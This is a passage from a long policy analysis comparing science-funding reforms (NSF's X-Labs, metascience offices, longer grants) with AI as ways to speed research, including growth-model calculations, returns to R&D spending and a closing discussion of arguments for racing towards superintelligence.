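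On the same day, Kratsios and Russell Vought, the White House budget director, sent agencies a memo on research priorities for fiscal 2028, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026). They ask for more grants of five years or longer, with all the money set aside at the start, and for small "fast grants" that agencies decide within a month. Much of the wording is soft, with phrases such as "should consider" and "are encouraged".

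McKenzie and Zhang (2025), in *FYI science policy briefs*, noted that the previous year's memo would not directly influence spending. The new memo has more force because it gave the largest research agencies 90 days, until October 19, to submit plans with specific actions and timetables. Clancy (2026), in *Tentative agreement on how science should be supported?*, also points to the budget office's authority over federal spending, which gives agencies a reason to comply.

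NSF has already made some changes. In May 2026 it announced $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, independent teams that resemble focused research organisations and receive money as they reach agreed milestones. In August it opened 12 funding calls that encourage researchers to ask for up to five years of support where the science justifies it. In September it launched an Office of Metascience within the director's office, and in *Office of Metascience (OD/OMS)* NSF promises to publish the office's experiments and findings.

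| Measure | Done by early December 2026 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| "Gold standard science" order | NSF has a plan for applying it | Evidence that research has become more reliable |
| Memo for fiscal 2028 | The deadline for agencies' action plans has passed | Budgets for the year from October 2027, which need Congress's approval |
| X-Labs | Calls for proposals on instruments and quantum systems | A nine-month planning phase, then the laboratories |
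| Office of Metascience | An office with a director | Research teams from early 2027, then findings |
| Longer grants | Calls that allow five-year awards | The research itself, and experiments on award length |

The planning phase for X-Labs was due to start in December, with up to $1.5 million to form and plan the projects, according to R&D World's *NSF’s $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. The first full laboratories therefore can't start before about September 2027. Correa (2026), head of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, puts the programme at roughly 2% of NSF's research budget.

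### Cuts from the same government

In 2025 the administration proposed cutting NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion (Faherty 2026, *New Science's Report on the NSF*). Across NSF, NIH and other agencies, the proposed cuts ranged from 40% to 60%. Congress refused, and NSF got about $8.75 billion, a cut of roughly 3%. In April 2026 the administration tried again, proposing $4 billion. Its request for that year also included money for NSF's metascience unit.

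Reform could hardly make up for a cut of that size. With $4 billion, NSF would have 46% of its present budget, so each dollar would need to produce about 2.2 times as much to keep total output level. The highest estimate given earlier for funding reform is 1.5 times. The agency would need a smaller increase if it could drop its weakest projects first, but reviewers aren't good at identifying them.

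Congress stopped the largest cuts but did not prevent disruption. Scientific American's *How to fix science* reports that NIH terminated nearly 5,900 grants in 2025. APS News' *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts* (2026) reports that by mid-April 2026 NSF had awarded only 613 grants in its financial year, about 20% of the usual number. *Funding Cuts, Public Trust, and AI Dominate Concerns for Physical Scientists* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that nearly a fifth of physical scientists surveyed had lost federal funding since early 2025.

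NSF has also lost about a third of its staff since February 2025, mostly through voluntary resignations, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. Managers have removed layers of hierarchy to speed up decisions, and they intend to start hiring again. But with the budget almost unchanged, each remaining employee handles about 50% more money. Kratsios and Vought want programme officers to use more judgement in choosing projects, which takes time they are now less likely to have.

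The disruption has also increased the paperwork that reformers want to reduce. Applications to NIH rose by 12.9% in 2025 while the success rate fell by 29.6%, so scientists wrote about 42% more applications for each grant awarded.

Trust may be a more lasting problem. Hughes scientists could take risks because they expected their funding to continue, but after thousands of terminations, researchers have less reason to trust a five-year promise from the government. A proposed rule could weaken that trust further by requiring a senior political appointee to confirm that each discretionary award advances the president's priorities. AIBS, an association of biologists, warns that researchers who expect a political check will change what they propose. They would probably avoid the unusual ideas that long grants and golden tickets are supposed to encourage.

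Clancy thinks the cuts and the reforms more likely reflect the different aims of groups within the governing coalition, including science reformers, populists and social conservatives, than a single strategy of breaking the old system to rebuild it. That seems right, since a planned rebuilding would be unlikely to begin by driving out so many of the people needed to run it.

Correa argues that a turbulent period is a good time to try new funding models. This has some merit, because scientists who are comfortable under the existing system have little reason to change it. But experiments run during an upheaval can mislead. A laboratory with five years of secure funding will look especially good next to laboratories whose scientists fear losing theirs, and the advantage might shrink in calmer times.

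Even a flat budget, the likely outcome for 2027, makes some reforms painful. Suppose an agency starts 100 five-year grants a year and pays for them one year at a time. If it switches to paying the full cost at the start, it still has to honour its old grants, so it can afford only 20 new ones in the first year, then 40, 60 and 80. Over four years it would start 200 grants instead of 400. It could then return to 100 a year, but young scientists looking for a first grant during those four years could find it harder to get one.

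Michael Lauer, who ran NIH's external grants until 2025, told Scientific American that the current reforms miss the main problems. He says these are small grants that keep scientists constantly raising money, salaries that depend on those grants, and yearly swings in federal budgets. One of the current reforms centralised NIH's review panels, which the agency expects will save $65 million a year, about 0.14% of its budget.

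### Choosing reforms without a measure of quality

Matt Faherty's interviews about NSF left him unsure which reforms work. He attributes this to the lack of a rigorous, widely accepted measure of the quality of scientific output, without which he thinks nobody can adequately judge most proposals for reforming the agency. Scientists have many theories about whether to fund people or projects, or how much power to give programme officers, but little hard evidence.

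The cuts made his work harder. When he studied NIH in 2022, scientists criticised it freely. In 2026 they were more defensive about NSF, and some were reluctant to talk at all, apparently because they feared their criticisms would help justify the cuts. Reform depends on people admitting what works badly, and the threat of cuts discourages them from doing so.

Faherty also found scientists much more open to experiments on funding than they had been four years earlier. Clancy sees the beginnings of a consensus, since both NSF's defenders and the officials who wanted to change it favoured more discretion for programme officers, more varied funding methods and better evidence.

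Faherty thinks most reforms can't be judged yet, but strongly supports most of Kratsios's recommendations. That position makes sense if the recommendation is to test the reforms, but it is harder to defend where officials already favour a particular one. For example, Kratsios and Vought suggest golden tickets because review panels tend to choose incremental work, but the best available test found that a single enthusiastic reviewer's choices did about as well as a lottery.

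The missing measure matters less for some reforms. An agency can count how many weeks a decision takes, or how many hours scientists spend on an application, without deciding what good science is. To judge longer grants, it has to decide. NSF says it will assess whether its changes improve "the quality and ambition of scientific results", and it would need some version of Faherty's measure to do so. An agency could show experts pairs of finished projects, without revealing how each was funded, and ask which contributed more. This method would be imperfect, slow and expensive, but better than counting citations.

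### What other countries have managed

*Eighteen ways of looking at metascience* (Wilsdon, 2026), published by the Research on Research Institute in November 2026, compares metascience in 18 countries and describes five arrangements. The state directs metascience in China and Japan, for example, while Austria and Canada leave it to their funding agencies. Germany and Brazil rely on scattered groups of researchers, and philanthropists and entrepreneurs have led the way in the United States. Only Britain had given the job to a dedicated national institution. The study doesn't rank these arrangements, so a government can't use it to determine which one would speed up its science.

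Most countries have little to work with. Twelve of the 18 case studies contain no figures for spending on metascience, and seven of the countries have no integrated national system for tracking research. Much of the work depends on volunteers and temporary staff. But metascience is older and larger than the work that goes by that name. China's researchers have studied science as a subject since 1982, and a search that began with papers nominated by the national teams found about 476,000 publications, compared with 59,000 under the labels metascientists use for themselves.

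Political interest is growing quickly. In October, ministers and senior officials from 17 countries endorsed a statement that welcomed metascience by name, and Ireland planned to launch its own unit in December. The Research on Research Institute's *Seize the Meta-Moment* (2026) includes a warning that governments may treat metascience as neutral and data-driven, although choosing what to fund also involves values. Wilsdon, the lead author, thinks the test is whether the data and the habit of experimenting survive once politicians lose interest.

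Britain is the most useful guide to speed, because its Metascience Unit began in 2024 with a friendlier government. The unit's trial of faster funding decisions led to their wider use about two years after the unit began. That is quick for a public body, but the trial changed an office procedure, and everyone could measure the result within months.

The British government has since tripled the unit's budget to £49 million through 2030, about 0.06% of public research spending. The unit would pay for itself if it made public research 0.06% more productive. In *Meta Morsels 4*, Curry (2026) reports that Jen Gold, the unit's co-founder, advises other governments to keep such units small, pay outside researchers as well as staff, build usable data systems, and win over senior managers.

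The Evidence Act led American agencies to set up evaluation offices, but many of these spent their time on compliance and produced little that managers could use. *Science Agencies Need Metascience Units* (Institute for Progress, 2026) therefore recommends giving the new units the authority to order experiments. Although the think tank strongly supports these units, it illustrates their possible benefit with an improvement of only 5% (a multiplier of 1.05), worth about $10 billion a year to American research.

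### Ricón's doubt about new institutions

José Luis Ricón, who wrote the 2022 essay on Nintil, doubts that many far better ways of organising science remain undiscovered. He compares scientific institutions to restaurants. Millions of owners are free to try something else, but nearly all restaurants have a kitchen, seats and a menu because that arrangement suits what customers want and what cooking costs. Legal systems have also grown more alike without anyone running experiments. Ricón suspects that even aliens would have something like a PhD, since young aliens would need to learn research by working with older ones.

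He adds that studying business should be easier than studying science, because profit shows fairly clearly who has succeeded. Yet people still disagree about whether a startup needs a co-founder. If that is still unsettled after decades of attention, metascientists may struggle to find general rules for running a laboratory.

Ricón was answering Michael Nielsen and Kanjun Qiu, who believe that the range of possible institutions is enormous and mostly unexplored. They argue that new institutions can escape diminishing returns. If Harvard receives another $10 million, it will spend the money on something it didn't consider worth funding with its first few billion, whereas a new institute can spend it on its best idea.

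Ricón largely concedes a weakness in the restaurant comparison. A bad restaurant loses its customers and closes, so similarity among the survivors is evidence that their methods work. In science, a few large funders make many of the decisions, and a successful institution has no reliable way to displace a poor one. Scientific institutions may therefore resemble each other because they all apply to the same agencies.

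He also predicted that the next big reform or new institution would owe little to academic metascience. X-Labs partly support this prediction. NSF credits metascience experts with helping to shape the programme, but FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs* traces the idea to a policy memo that two scientists, Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques, wrote in 2020. They had noticed a gap and proposed a way to fill it, which is how Ricón thinks reform should work.

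His argument makes a very large multiplier from new institutions less likely, and it supports a guess near the low end of the range for funding reform. That doesn't make reform pointless, since he thinks small savings of scientists' time are valuable, especially when they compound.

### Devezer's doubt about a central office

Berna Devezer, one of the critics of the retracted paper on replicability, objects to NSF's new office on principle. She calls scientific processes "too complex and too varied to optimize with a central lever" in an article that Curry quotes. She fears that an office built to find single answers and spread them across an agency would reshape science around what is easy to measure and leave less room for slow basic research. The sociologist David Peterson has made a similar complaint about replication reforms and wants reformers to work on the problems of specific fields.

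Jason Gallo, who runs the office, responded to such worries at a meeting in Barcelona in November. He promised to consult researchers, have outsiders evaluate the experiments and publish every finding, including the negative ones. These are good protections against a biased office, but they don't fully answer Devezer, because an honest office could still apply an average result to fields where it doesn't hold.

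It would be better to test each reform separately in each field, but this takes many grants. If 20% of ordinary grants led to an important result and a reform raised the share to 25%, a trial would need about 2,200 grants to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running the trial separately in each of NSF's eight directorates would take about 17,500 grants. In a normal year, NSF has awarded only about 3,000 by mid-April.

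NSF will therefore have to combine fields for some questions, and Devezer's objection applies most strongly to those. It applies much less to forms and waiting times, which annoy both physicists and sociologists. A central office could safely start with these and leave choices about the length or style of research to individual programmes.

### How much could arrive within ten years?

Turning an idea into a working reform has usually taken years. Focused research organisations will have taken about seven years to go from the 2020 memo to full X-Labs. In 2012 the economist Pierre Azoulay called for experiments on science funding and worried that the idea would "sound utopian", according to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. Ten years later a law directed NSF to consider such experiments, and NSF's metascience office opened four years later.

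AI spreads much faster than institutions change because a scientist can usually start using it without waiting for a committee. In Anthropic's survey of quantitative social scientists, regular use of coding agents doubled in seven months. But slow institutions also limit what AI can achieve. Backlogs of untested hypotheses are growing, and the wait for clinical trials is long. The US government's Genesis Mission aims to use AI to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, far below the tenfold gain that Amodei expects.

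A rough estimate of how much reform could deliver in ten years depends on how many institutions adopt it. The share of journals requiring data sharing rose from 27% to 52% in about seven years. At that pace, about half of the journals without such a rule would adopt one within ten years. The table assumes that half of the funders that haven't adopted a reform would also do so in that time, and shows how much of the reform's full gain this would produce.

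| Reform | Share of full gain in year ten | Average over the ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Faster decisions and less paperwork | 50% | 35% |
| Longer grants, adopted now | 50% | 20% |
| Longer grants, adopted after a trial | 10% | 1% |

In the first row, funders test the reform for two years and spread it over the next three, and scientists benefit at once. With longer grants, a fifth of the grants switch each year as old ones end, and better results take another four years to appear, as they did for Hughes scientists. The last row adds a five-year trial before anyone switches, which uses up most of the decade.

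Funders can avoid most of that delay by testing a reform as they adopt it. An agency could lengthen a randomly chosen half of its grants now. It would get the gains in the second row and find out by the early 2030s whether to lengthen the other half.

Changes to clinical trial rules could help sooner, since a better rule for Phase 3 benefits any drug ready to enter it. But a drug can benefit at every stage only if its development starts after the rules change. By the earlier estimate, such a drug would take about seven years with existing AI, so governments would have to act by about 2029 for it to reach patients by 2036.

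The figures in the table also assume that nobody reverses the reforms. Many scientists in the United States now associate metascience with an administration that tried to halve their funding, and a later government could close the new offices for that reason alone. Given that risk, between a tenth and a half of reform's full gain would plausibly be in place after ten years, with a third as a reasonable single guess. The average share over the decade would be lower, perhaps a fifth.

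## Putting both gains on one scale

AI developers state their promised gains in years of progress, whereas the evidence on reform is in multipliers such as 1.15 or 1.5. The growth equation of Bloom and colleagues can convert multipliers into years. On their estimates, a tool that makes research ten times as productive delivers only about fifty years of progress in ten years, because faster researchers also reach the harder problems sooner.

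### From a multiplier to years of progress

In the equation, technology grows at a rate of α × S × A^(−β), where A is the level of technology and S is the number of researchers. Suppose technology normally grows by 1% a year. With a β of 3.1, the estimate for the American economy, each 1% advance makes further growth about 3.1% harder, so the number of researchers has to rise by about 3.1% a year to keep growth at 1%. A₀ is the level of technology on this normal path.

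Now suppose that a reform or tool multiplies research productivity by *m* overnight. Growth jumps to *m* percent a year, and A pulls ahead of A₀. Let

R = (A/A₀)^3.1

R measures how much harder research has become than it would have been at the same date on the normal path. It starts at 1. Dividing by this extra difficulty gives

growth of A = 1% × m/R

A therefore grows faster than A₀ by (m/R − 1) percent a year. R grows 3.1 times as fast as the ratio A/A₀, so

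yearly change in R = 0.031 × (m/R − 1) × R = 0.031 × (m − R)

Each year, R closes about 3.1% of the remaining gap between itself and *m*. Starting from 1, after *t* years it reaches

R = m − (m − 1)e^(−0.031t)

The last step converts R back into time. The natural logarithm of A/A₀ is ln(R)/3.1, and one year of normal progress adds 0.01 to the logarithm of technology. So

extra years of progress = 100 × ln(m − (m − 1)e^(−0.031t)) / 3.1

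For example, if *m* is 2 and *t* is 10, then e^(−0.31) is 0.733 and R is 1.267. The logarithm of 1.267 is 0.236, which gives 7.6 extra years. Ten years of progress would have happened anyway, so the total for the decade is 17.6 years' worth.

| Research multiplier | Extra years after one decade | Extra years eventually | Eventual gain in technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 6 | 6% |
| 2 | 7.6 | 22 | 25% |
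| 10 | 39 | 74 | 110% |
| 58 | 90 | 131 | 270% |

Fifty years of progress in ten requires a research multiplier of about 10, and fifty years in five, which is also in Amodei's range, requires about 22. A hundred years in ten requires about 58, so sustaining a tenfold pace for a decade takes much more than a tenfold multiplier. With a multiplier of 10, growth starts at 10% a year but falls to about 3% by the tenth year, because research is by then 3.4 times as hard as it would otherwise have been.

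### Why the gain levels off

A multiplier that arrives once and then stays constant raises the eventual level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. As R approaches *m*, the extra difficulty cancels the extra productivity and growth returns to 1%. In a 2017 version of their paper, Bloom and colleagues show that, in the long run,

growth of technology = growth in research effort / β

The multiplier *m* doesn't appear in this formula. If research effort grows by 3.1% a year and β is 3.1, long-run growth is 1% a year whether *m* is 1.2 or 10.

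Research effort that grows by 3.1% a year doubles in about 22 years. A reform that doubles research productivity has the same effect as one such doubling, so it eventually gives technology a permanent lead of about 22 years over where it would otherwise be. Only about a third of that lead appears in the first decade.

Growth would stay higher only if the multiplier kept rising. If metascience units found improvements worth 1% of research productivity every year, long-run growth would rise from 1% to about 1.3%. AI has a better chance of producing continuing gains, since its developers keep improving it. But sustaining growth of 10% a year would require effective research effort to rise by 31% every year, and tasks that AI can't do would become a bottleneck.

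It also matters when a multiplier arrives. If it climbs steadily from 1 to 10 over the decade, the extra progress is about 20 years instead of 39.

### How much depends on β

The table shows the extra years after a decade for other values of β, still assuming normal growth of 1% a year.

| β | Multiplier of 1.2 | Multiplier of 2 | Multiplier of 10 | Multiplier needed for 50 years in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
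| 0 | 2.0 | 10 | 90 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 9.1 | 62 | 6 |
| 2.4 | 1.7 | 8.1 | 45 | 9 |
| 3.1 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 39 | 10 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 6.2 | 27 | 23 |

A small multiplier gives nearly the same result whatever β is, because it doesn't push technology far enough ahead for the extra difficulty to matter. A multiplier of 10 gives anything from 27 to 90 years, depending on β. Someone who rejects the estimate of 3.1 for β therefore has reason to revise their view of what AI could do, but little reason to revise their view of reform.

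The required multiplier also depends on the assumed rate of normal growth. Bloom and colleagues' long-run figures imply growth of about 1.65% a year instead of 1%. At that rate, each "year of normal progress" is larger, and achieving fifty of them in a decade would take a multiplier of about 18.

These results are not a forecast for biology. The economists calculated no β for medicine, because it would depend on the units they used for health. Their 2017 figures show how uncertain such a forecast would be. Research productivity against cancer fell by 0.6% a year when they measured research effort by publications, and by 5.7% a year when they measured it by clinical trials. If these rates replaced 3.1% in the formula, a multiplier of 10 would give 70 or 28 extra years, and a multiplier of 2 would give nine or six. These estimates also assume that the whole decline came from using up easier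 discoveries, but some of it may have come from stricter regulation.

### Reform and AI on the same scale

Multiplying the ranges for funding reform (1.05 to 1.5) and better research practice (1 to 1.15) gives a combined range of about 1.05 to 1.7, with 1.2 as a single guess. The AI figures come from the scenarios by Anthropic's economists.

The last column of the table adjusts for the time the gains take to arrive. The reform figure uses the estimate that institutions would deliver about a fifth of the full gain on average over the decade. AI spreads faster, so its figure is based on the assumption that its multiplier rises steadily to its full value in the tenth year.

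| Change | Research multiplier | Extra years in a decade, arriving at once | Extra years in a decade, arriving gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform of funding and research practice | 1.05–1.7 | 0.4–5.5 | 0.1–1.2 |
| Existing AI fully used, laboratory science | 1.4 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Existing AI fully used, computing | 2 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| AI does all non-physical work, laboratory science | 3–4 | 14–19 | 7–9 |
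| AI does all non-physical work, computing | 15–16 | 50–52 | 25–26 |

The single guess for reform is 1.7 extra years if everyone adopts it at once and about four months if they adopt it at a realistic pace. Existing AI would be available either way, so reform should be compared with what frontier AI adds to existing AI. In laboratory science, that is about 10 to 16 years if both arrive at once, or 5 to 7.5 years if they arrive gradually. Even the top of the range for reform is well below these figures.

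The AI figures are not very reliable. They depend on AI being able to do every research task that isn't hands-on, and nobody has shown that such an AI would produce discoveries in proportion to the tasks it did. The reform figures come from experiments, although these measured citations more often than discoveries.

The most ambitious AI scenario also falls short of much of what developers promise. A multiplier of 16 would deliver about 62 years of progress in ten years, which is enough to meet a promise of 50 years but not 100. In laboratory science, a multiplier of 3 or 4 would deliver 24 to 29 years of progress in the same period, so AI would have to do much more than take over the thinking to fulfill Amodei's promise for biology.

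The range for reform leaves out changes to clinical trial rules, which would shorten the wait for each drug rather than multiply research output, but their effect can still be measured in years. If the path from idea to patient shrinks from 13.5 years to 10.25, as in the earlier estimate for reform alone, each later drug arrives 3.25 years sooner. A research multiplier of 1.4 would produce about the same lead in a decade. Reform with existing AI gives a lead of 6.25 years, and reform with frontier AI gives at least 7.75.

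Unlike the lead from a research multiplier, the lead from a shorter drug process stops growing once every drug has gone through that process. The full lead also takes about as long to appear as the process itself takes. But for medicine, it is nearly twice the 1.7 extra years guessed for all the other reforms together.

### Spending more instead

A government that wants more science could also pay for more of it. In the growth equation, 20% more researchers have the same effect as a research multiplier of 1.2. American research spending averages about 2.7% of GDP, so the additional researchers would cost an extra 0.5% of GDP a year.

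That is the favourable case, because additional researchers may be less able or duplicate each other's work. The table shows the factor by which a country would need to increase its current spending to match a given multiplier, depending on how much research output rises when spending doubles.

| Multiplier to match | Output doubles | Output rises by 68% | Output rises by 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
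| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 22 | over 20,000 |

So more spending could plausibly match the gains from reform, but not the gains that AI developers describe. Even in the first column, matching a multiplier of 10 would take 27% of GDP.

In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Jones and Summers (2020) estimate the return on research spending by imagining that a country stops all research for one year and then resumes where it left off. The country saves 2.7% of a year's GDP but reaches every later level of income a year late. If research drives all growth in income per person, this delay leaves the country 1.8% poorer from then on. At a discount rate of 5%, that permanent loss is worth 1.8/0.05, or 36% of a year's GDP. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives an average benefit of about $13 for each dollar of research.

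This method improves on case studies of successful inventions because it includes the cost of every failed project. Its main weakness is the assumption that research drives all growth. If new ideas are useful only once firms have built new equipment, the equipment is part of the cost, and the return falls to about $4. A 20-year delay before research yields benefits would cut the return to $4.90. Counting longer lives, or the product improvements that official statistics miss, raises it, to more than $20 in some of Jones and Summers's estimates. They consider $5 conservative.

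These are average returns, but a government needs to know the return on the next dollar. Jones and Summers estimate that return at $3.70 to $11.40, depending on how steeply returns diminish and how much today's discoveries help later ones. Putting a β of 3.1 into their formula gives about $6.30. This is less than half the average return because a lead created by extra research gradually fades, just as it does after a one-off multiplier. Even in their most pessimistic case, where doubling research raises its output by only 17%, extra spending earns 16% a year.

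Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, use history instead. They examined every significant postwar change in the research budgets of five American federal agencies, tried to isolate those that weren't reactions to the economy, and followed business-sector productivity for 15 years after each. Increases in non-defence research funding raised productivity, but the effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. They found little evidence that defence research had a lasting effect, perhaps because much of it is secret.

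They express their results in terms of research capital, which is the accumulated value of past research after allowing for its gradual loss of usefulness. A 1% increase in non-defence public research capital directly raises productivity by about 0.06%. That capital averages 3.9% of GDP, so the increase costs 0.039% of GDP and returns 0.06% every year, a yearly return of about 150%. Their full range is 140% to 210%, which is lower than the 150% to 300% in an earlier version of the paper but still very high.

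On these figures, matching the 1.7 extra years expected from reform would take about 28% more non-defence research capital, worth about 1.1% of GDP, plus the cost of maintaining it. That looks cheap compared with an extra 0.5% of GDP every year for a decade. However, NASA received the largest share of the extra money in the data, followed by the NIH, and the returns to a large engineering programme may be a poor guide to the returns to more university grants today.

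Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, built on Jones and Summers' method to decide what to support. It concluded that science policy and skilled immigration would probably meet its bar for funding, but it remained fairly sceptical that faster innovation should be society's main priority. That seems reasonable, given that the returns are high but uncertain.

The formula assumes that better research turns into better technology immediately. If the delay averages about six years, as Jones and Summers' middle estimate suggests, much of the first decade's gain from reform, AI or extra money would arrive after the decade had ended.

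Extra spending also requires more trained scientists, and a country can't double their number in a year as it can its research budget. Jones and Summers think immigration and early exposure to scientific careers could greatly enlarge the supply. AI could add research capacity faster, at least for work that isn't physical.

### A ten-year project

Most research involves some work that AI can speed up and some that only institutions can, though this report has so far compared reform and AI as rivals. A project might, for example, involve three years of thinking, four years of experiments, and three years of administration and waiting for approval.

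| | Thinking | Experiments | Administration and approval | Total years | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| AI makes thinking ten times faster | 0.3 | 4 | 3 | 7.3 | 1.37 |
| Reform halves administration | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 1.18 |
| Both | 0.3 | 4 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 1.72 |

If the two changes had independent effects, their combined speed would be 1.37 × 1.18, or 1.61. The actual figure is 1.72, so the changes are complements. If AI saves a share *a* of the original time and reform saves a share *b* on a different part of the work, the combined speed is 1/(1 − a − b). The product of the separate speeds is 1/((1 − a)(1 − b)), or 1/(1 − a − b + ab), which is smaller because of the extra *ab* in the denominator.

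Reform saves a year and a half with or without AI, but this is a larger share of a shorter project: 15% of ten years without AI and about 21% of 7.3 years with it. For a laboratory that runs such projects one after another, reform adds 0.18 completed projects per decade without AI and 0.35 with it.

### What becomes scarce when reasoning is cheap

Several recent papers examine which parts of research would limit science if AI made reasoning abundant. DeBardeleben (2026) gives the fullest answer in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper. He expects four things to become scarce: good choices about what to study, access to physical experiments, validation of results, and institutions that can take responsibility for decisions.

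DeBardeleben partly accepts the objection that capable AI would also make choosing and validating easier, since both involve reasoning. But he argues that reasoning can't supply a measurement nobody has made, and that a machine can't be held accountable as an institution can. The point about measurements is convincing. The point about accountability is less convincing, because a society could decide to let machines make more of these decisions, even if that were unwise.

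Mathematics already shows the change he describes. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a model that had worked on about 4,000 open problems. Many of the proofs came with computer-checked versions, but mathematicians still have to review the rest and work out how all the results fit with what they know. Progress is very fast where a computer can also do the checking. One long-running table lists the largest known networks of certain kinds in 126 categories, and contributors broke records in 80 of them between January and early October 2026.

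Lovén (2026), in *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, is more pessimistic about validation. He argues that AI has made judgement easy to imitate. An AI-written review of a paper can look like an expert's even if nobody has checked anything, so readers learn less from knowing that a paper passed review. He expects verified results, public trust and reliable records of how results were produced to become scarce. His main worry is that there is a limit to how much AI judgement a scientific community will accept before it stops trusting its own journals and funding panels. He concedes that nobody yet seems to measure this limit, which makes it hard to tell how close any field is to it.

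If Lovén is right, reforms to research practice become more valuable as AI improves. In the earlier example, removing false leads cut follow-up work by a quarter, which gave a research multiplier of 1.08 in a field that spends 30% of its effort on follow-up. The other 70% goes to producing leads. If AI reduced that effort to a tenth, total effort would fall from 100 to 37, and the same reform would cut it to 29.5, a multiplier of 1.25. The reform's benefit would be smaller if AI also reduced the effort of follow-up, but in laboratory science much of that is physical work.

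Shared instruments become more valuable for a similar reason. *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, an essay by someone who works in philanthropy, argues that as hypotheses become easier to produce, testing them becomes the bottleneck. It therefore recommends moving public money from grants for particular ideas to microscopes, particle beams and other equipment that many laboratories can use. Funders can buy such equipment without guessing which hypothesis is right. The essay notes that China is building more than 90 very large research facilities, and warns that America could lead in AI and still be unable to test the hypotheses its AI generates.

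Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, use AlphaFold as an example from AI's history. For years before AlphaFold, researchers who predicted protein structures had tested their methods in a regular contest with shared scoring rules. The contest gave them a common problem and let them see who was making progress, and AlphaFold came out of that effort. Other fields could set up similar contests, but universities seldom reward scientists for building the datasets and benchmarks these contests require.

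Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, reach a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite premise. They think a shortage of reasoning increasingly limits science and teams of AI agents can relieve it, but they still want institutions redesigned around verification and accountability. They worry in particular that funders will use AI carelessly to judge applications and so reward proposals for resembling past work. That would defeat the purpose of most funding reforms.

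These papers are arguments about the future, supported by few measurements. But they all conclude, from quite different starting points, that better AI makes testing and checking more valuable. Scientists in the Google survey reported backlogs of untested hypotheses, which suggests that this value is already rising.

### Where AI replaces a reform

Reform and AI are substitutes when they save the same time. Suppose half of the three years of administration in the ten-year project is paperwork and half is waiting for approval. Reform would abolish the paperwork, while AI could do it ten times faster. AI alone would cut the project to 5.95 years, and adding the reform would cut it only to 5.8. The reform would therefore raise speed by less than 3%, compared with 18% without AI.

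Grant applications look like a good example. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth (2026) writes that American applications have grown from four pages in the 1950s to over 100, and argues that faster tools will not solve bureaucratic problems like this one. But AI is good at writing a hundred pages of persuasive prose. If every scientist could use it to write an application in a tenth of the time, shortening the form would save far less time.

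But applicants compete for a fixed amount of money. If each application takes a tenth of the time but scientists send five times as many, they still save half their writing time, while reviewers have five times as much to read. Reviewers may then use AI to screen what applicants used AI to write. Lovén calls this an arms race in which neither side gains a lasting advantage, and expects applications to become more alike in style without becoming better science. AI would then be a substitute for shortening the form, but would increase the need to limit applications or to choose among the good ones partly by lottery.

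The infrastructure essay claims more broadly that AI is undermining the case for improving the supply of ideas through better grants. This is probably right about schemes meant mainly to produce more hypotheses. It is less persuasive about how funders choose between hypotheses, which DeBardeleben expects to become harder and more important as the number of hypotheses grows. Long grants that let a scientist pursue an unlikely idea might lose some value if AI could explore the idea in an afternoon, but would keep most of it if the idea needed five years of work with mice.

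The same distinction applies to new institutions. DeBardeleben suggests that scientific software could become so easy to write that scientists treat it as disposable. AI agents might then need only a week to produce a rival to a software tool that a focused research organisation spent five years building. If the organisation spent those years collecting measurements instead, it would have data that AI can't reproduce and that would make AI more useful.

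## Applying the result to the case for racing

If frontier AI will cure common diseases, people will die waiting for it each year it is delayed. Better institutions and existing AI might save some of those people even if frontier AI comes later, which would weaken the case for racing.

### The argument that delay costs lives

The journalist Kelsey Piper set out the argument for racing in a 2023 essay, *The costs of caution*. A critic of a proposed pause in AI development had told its supporters to think of people with terminal illnesses, and Piper thought the objection deserved a full answer. About 150,000 people die every day, and five million children under five die each year. AI that could do research might increase the number of biomedical researchers from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions. She argued that anyone who expected a cure for cancer by 2200 should therefore see a good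 chance of one within years of such AI arriving.

Piper thought faster AI might be the best hope for her grandparents, then in their nineties, to live more than a few more years. She still wanted developers to slow down, because the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe seemed too high. Three years later, in *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?*, Piper (2026) observed that AI's defenders tend to talk about science when they have to justify the technology to the public, and asked where the results were.

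According to the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, company executives often argue more bluntly that if AI will cure cancer, anyone who slows it down is in effect letting people die, and the biggest risk is going too slowly.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI, makes the most careful case for speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. By his figures, about 170,000 people die every day, so the world without such AI isn't safe either.

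He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing, their chance of dying each year would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Someone who only wanted to maximise expected years of life should accept any risk of extinction below 97%. If superintelligence added just 20 years to the average life, the limit would be one in three.

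These limits come from comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever, a choice hardly anyone faces. Bostrom therefore also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the results of his simplest model. If safety research cuts the remaining risk by 10% each year, the best wait is zero when the risk starts at 5%, about eight months at 20%, and more than nine years at 50%.

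He also thinks that waiting is most useful late in the process, once researchers can test the actual system instead of guessing what it will be like. He advises moving quickly towards very capable AI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

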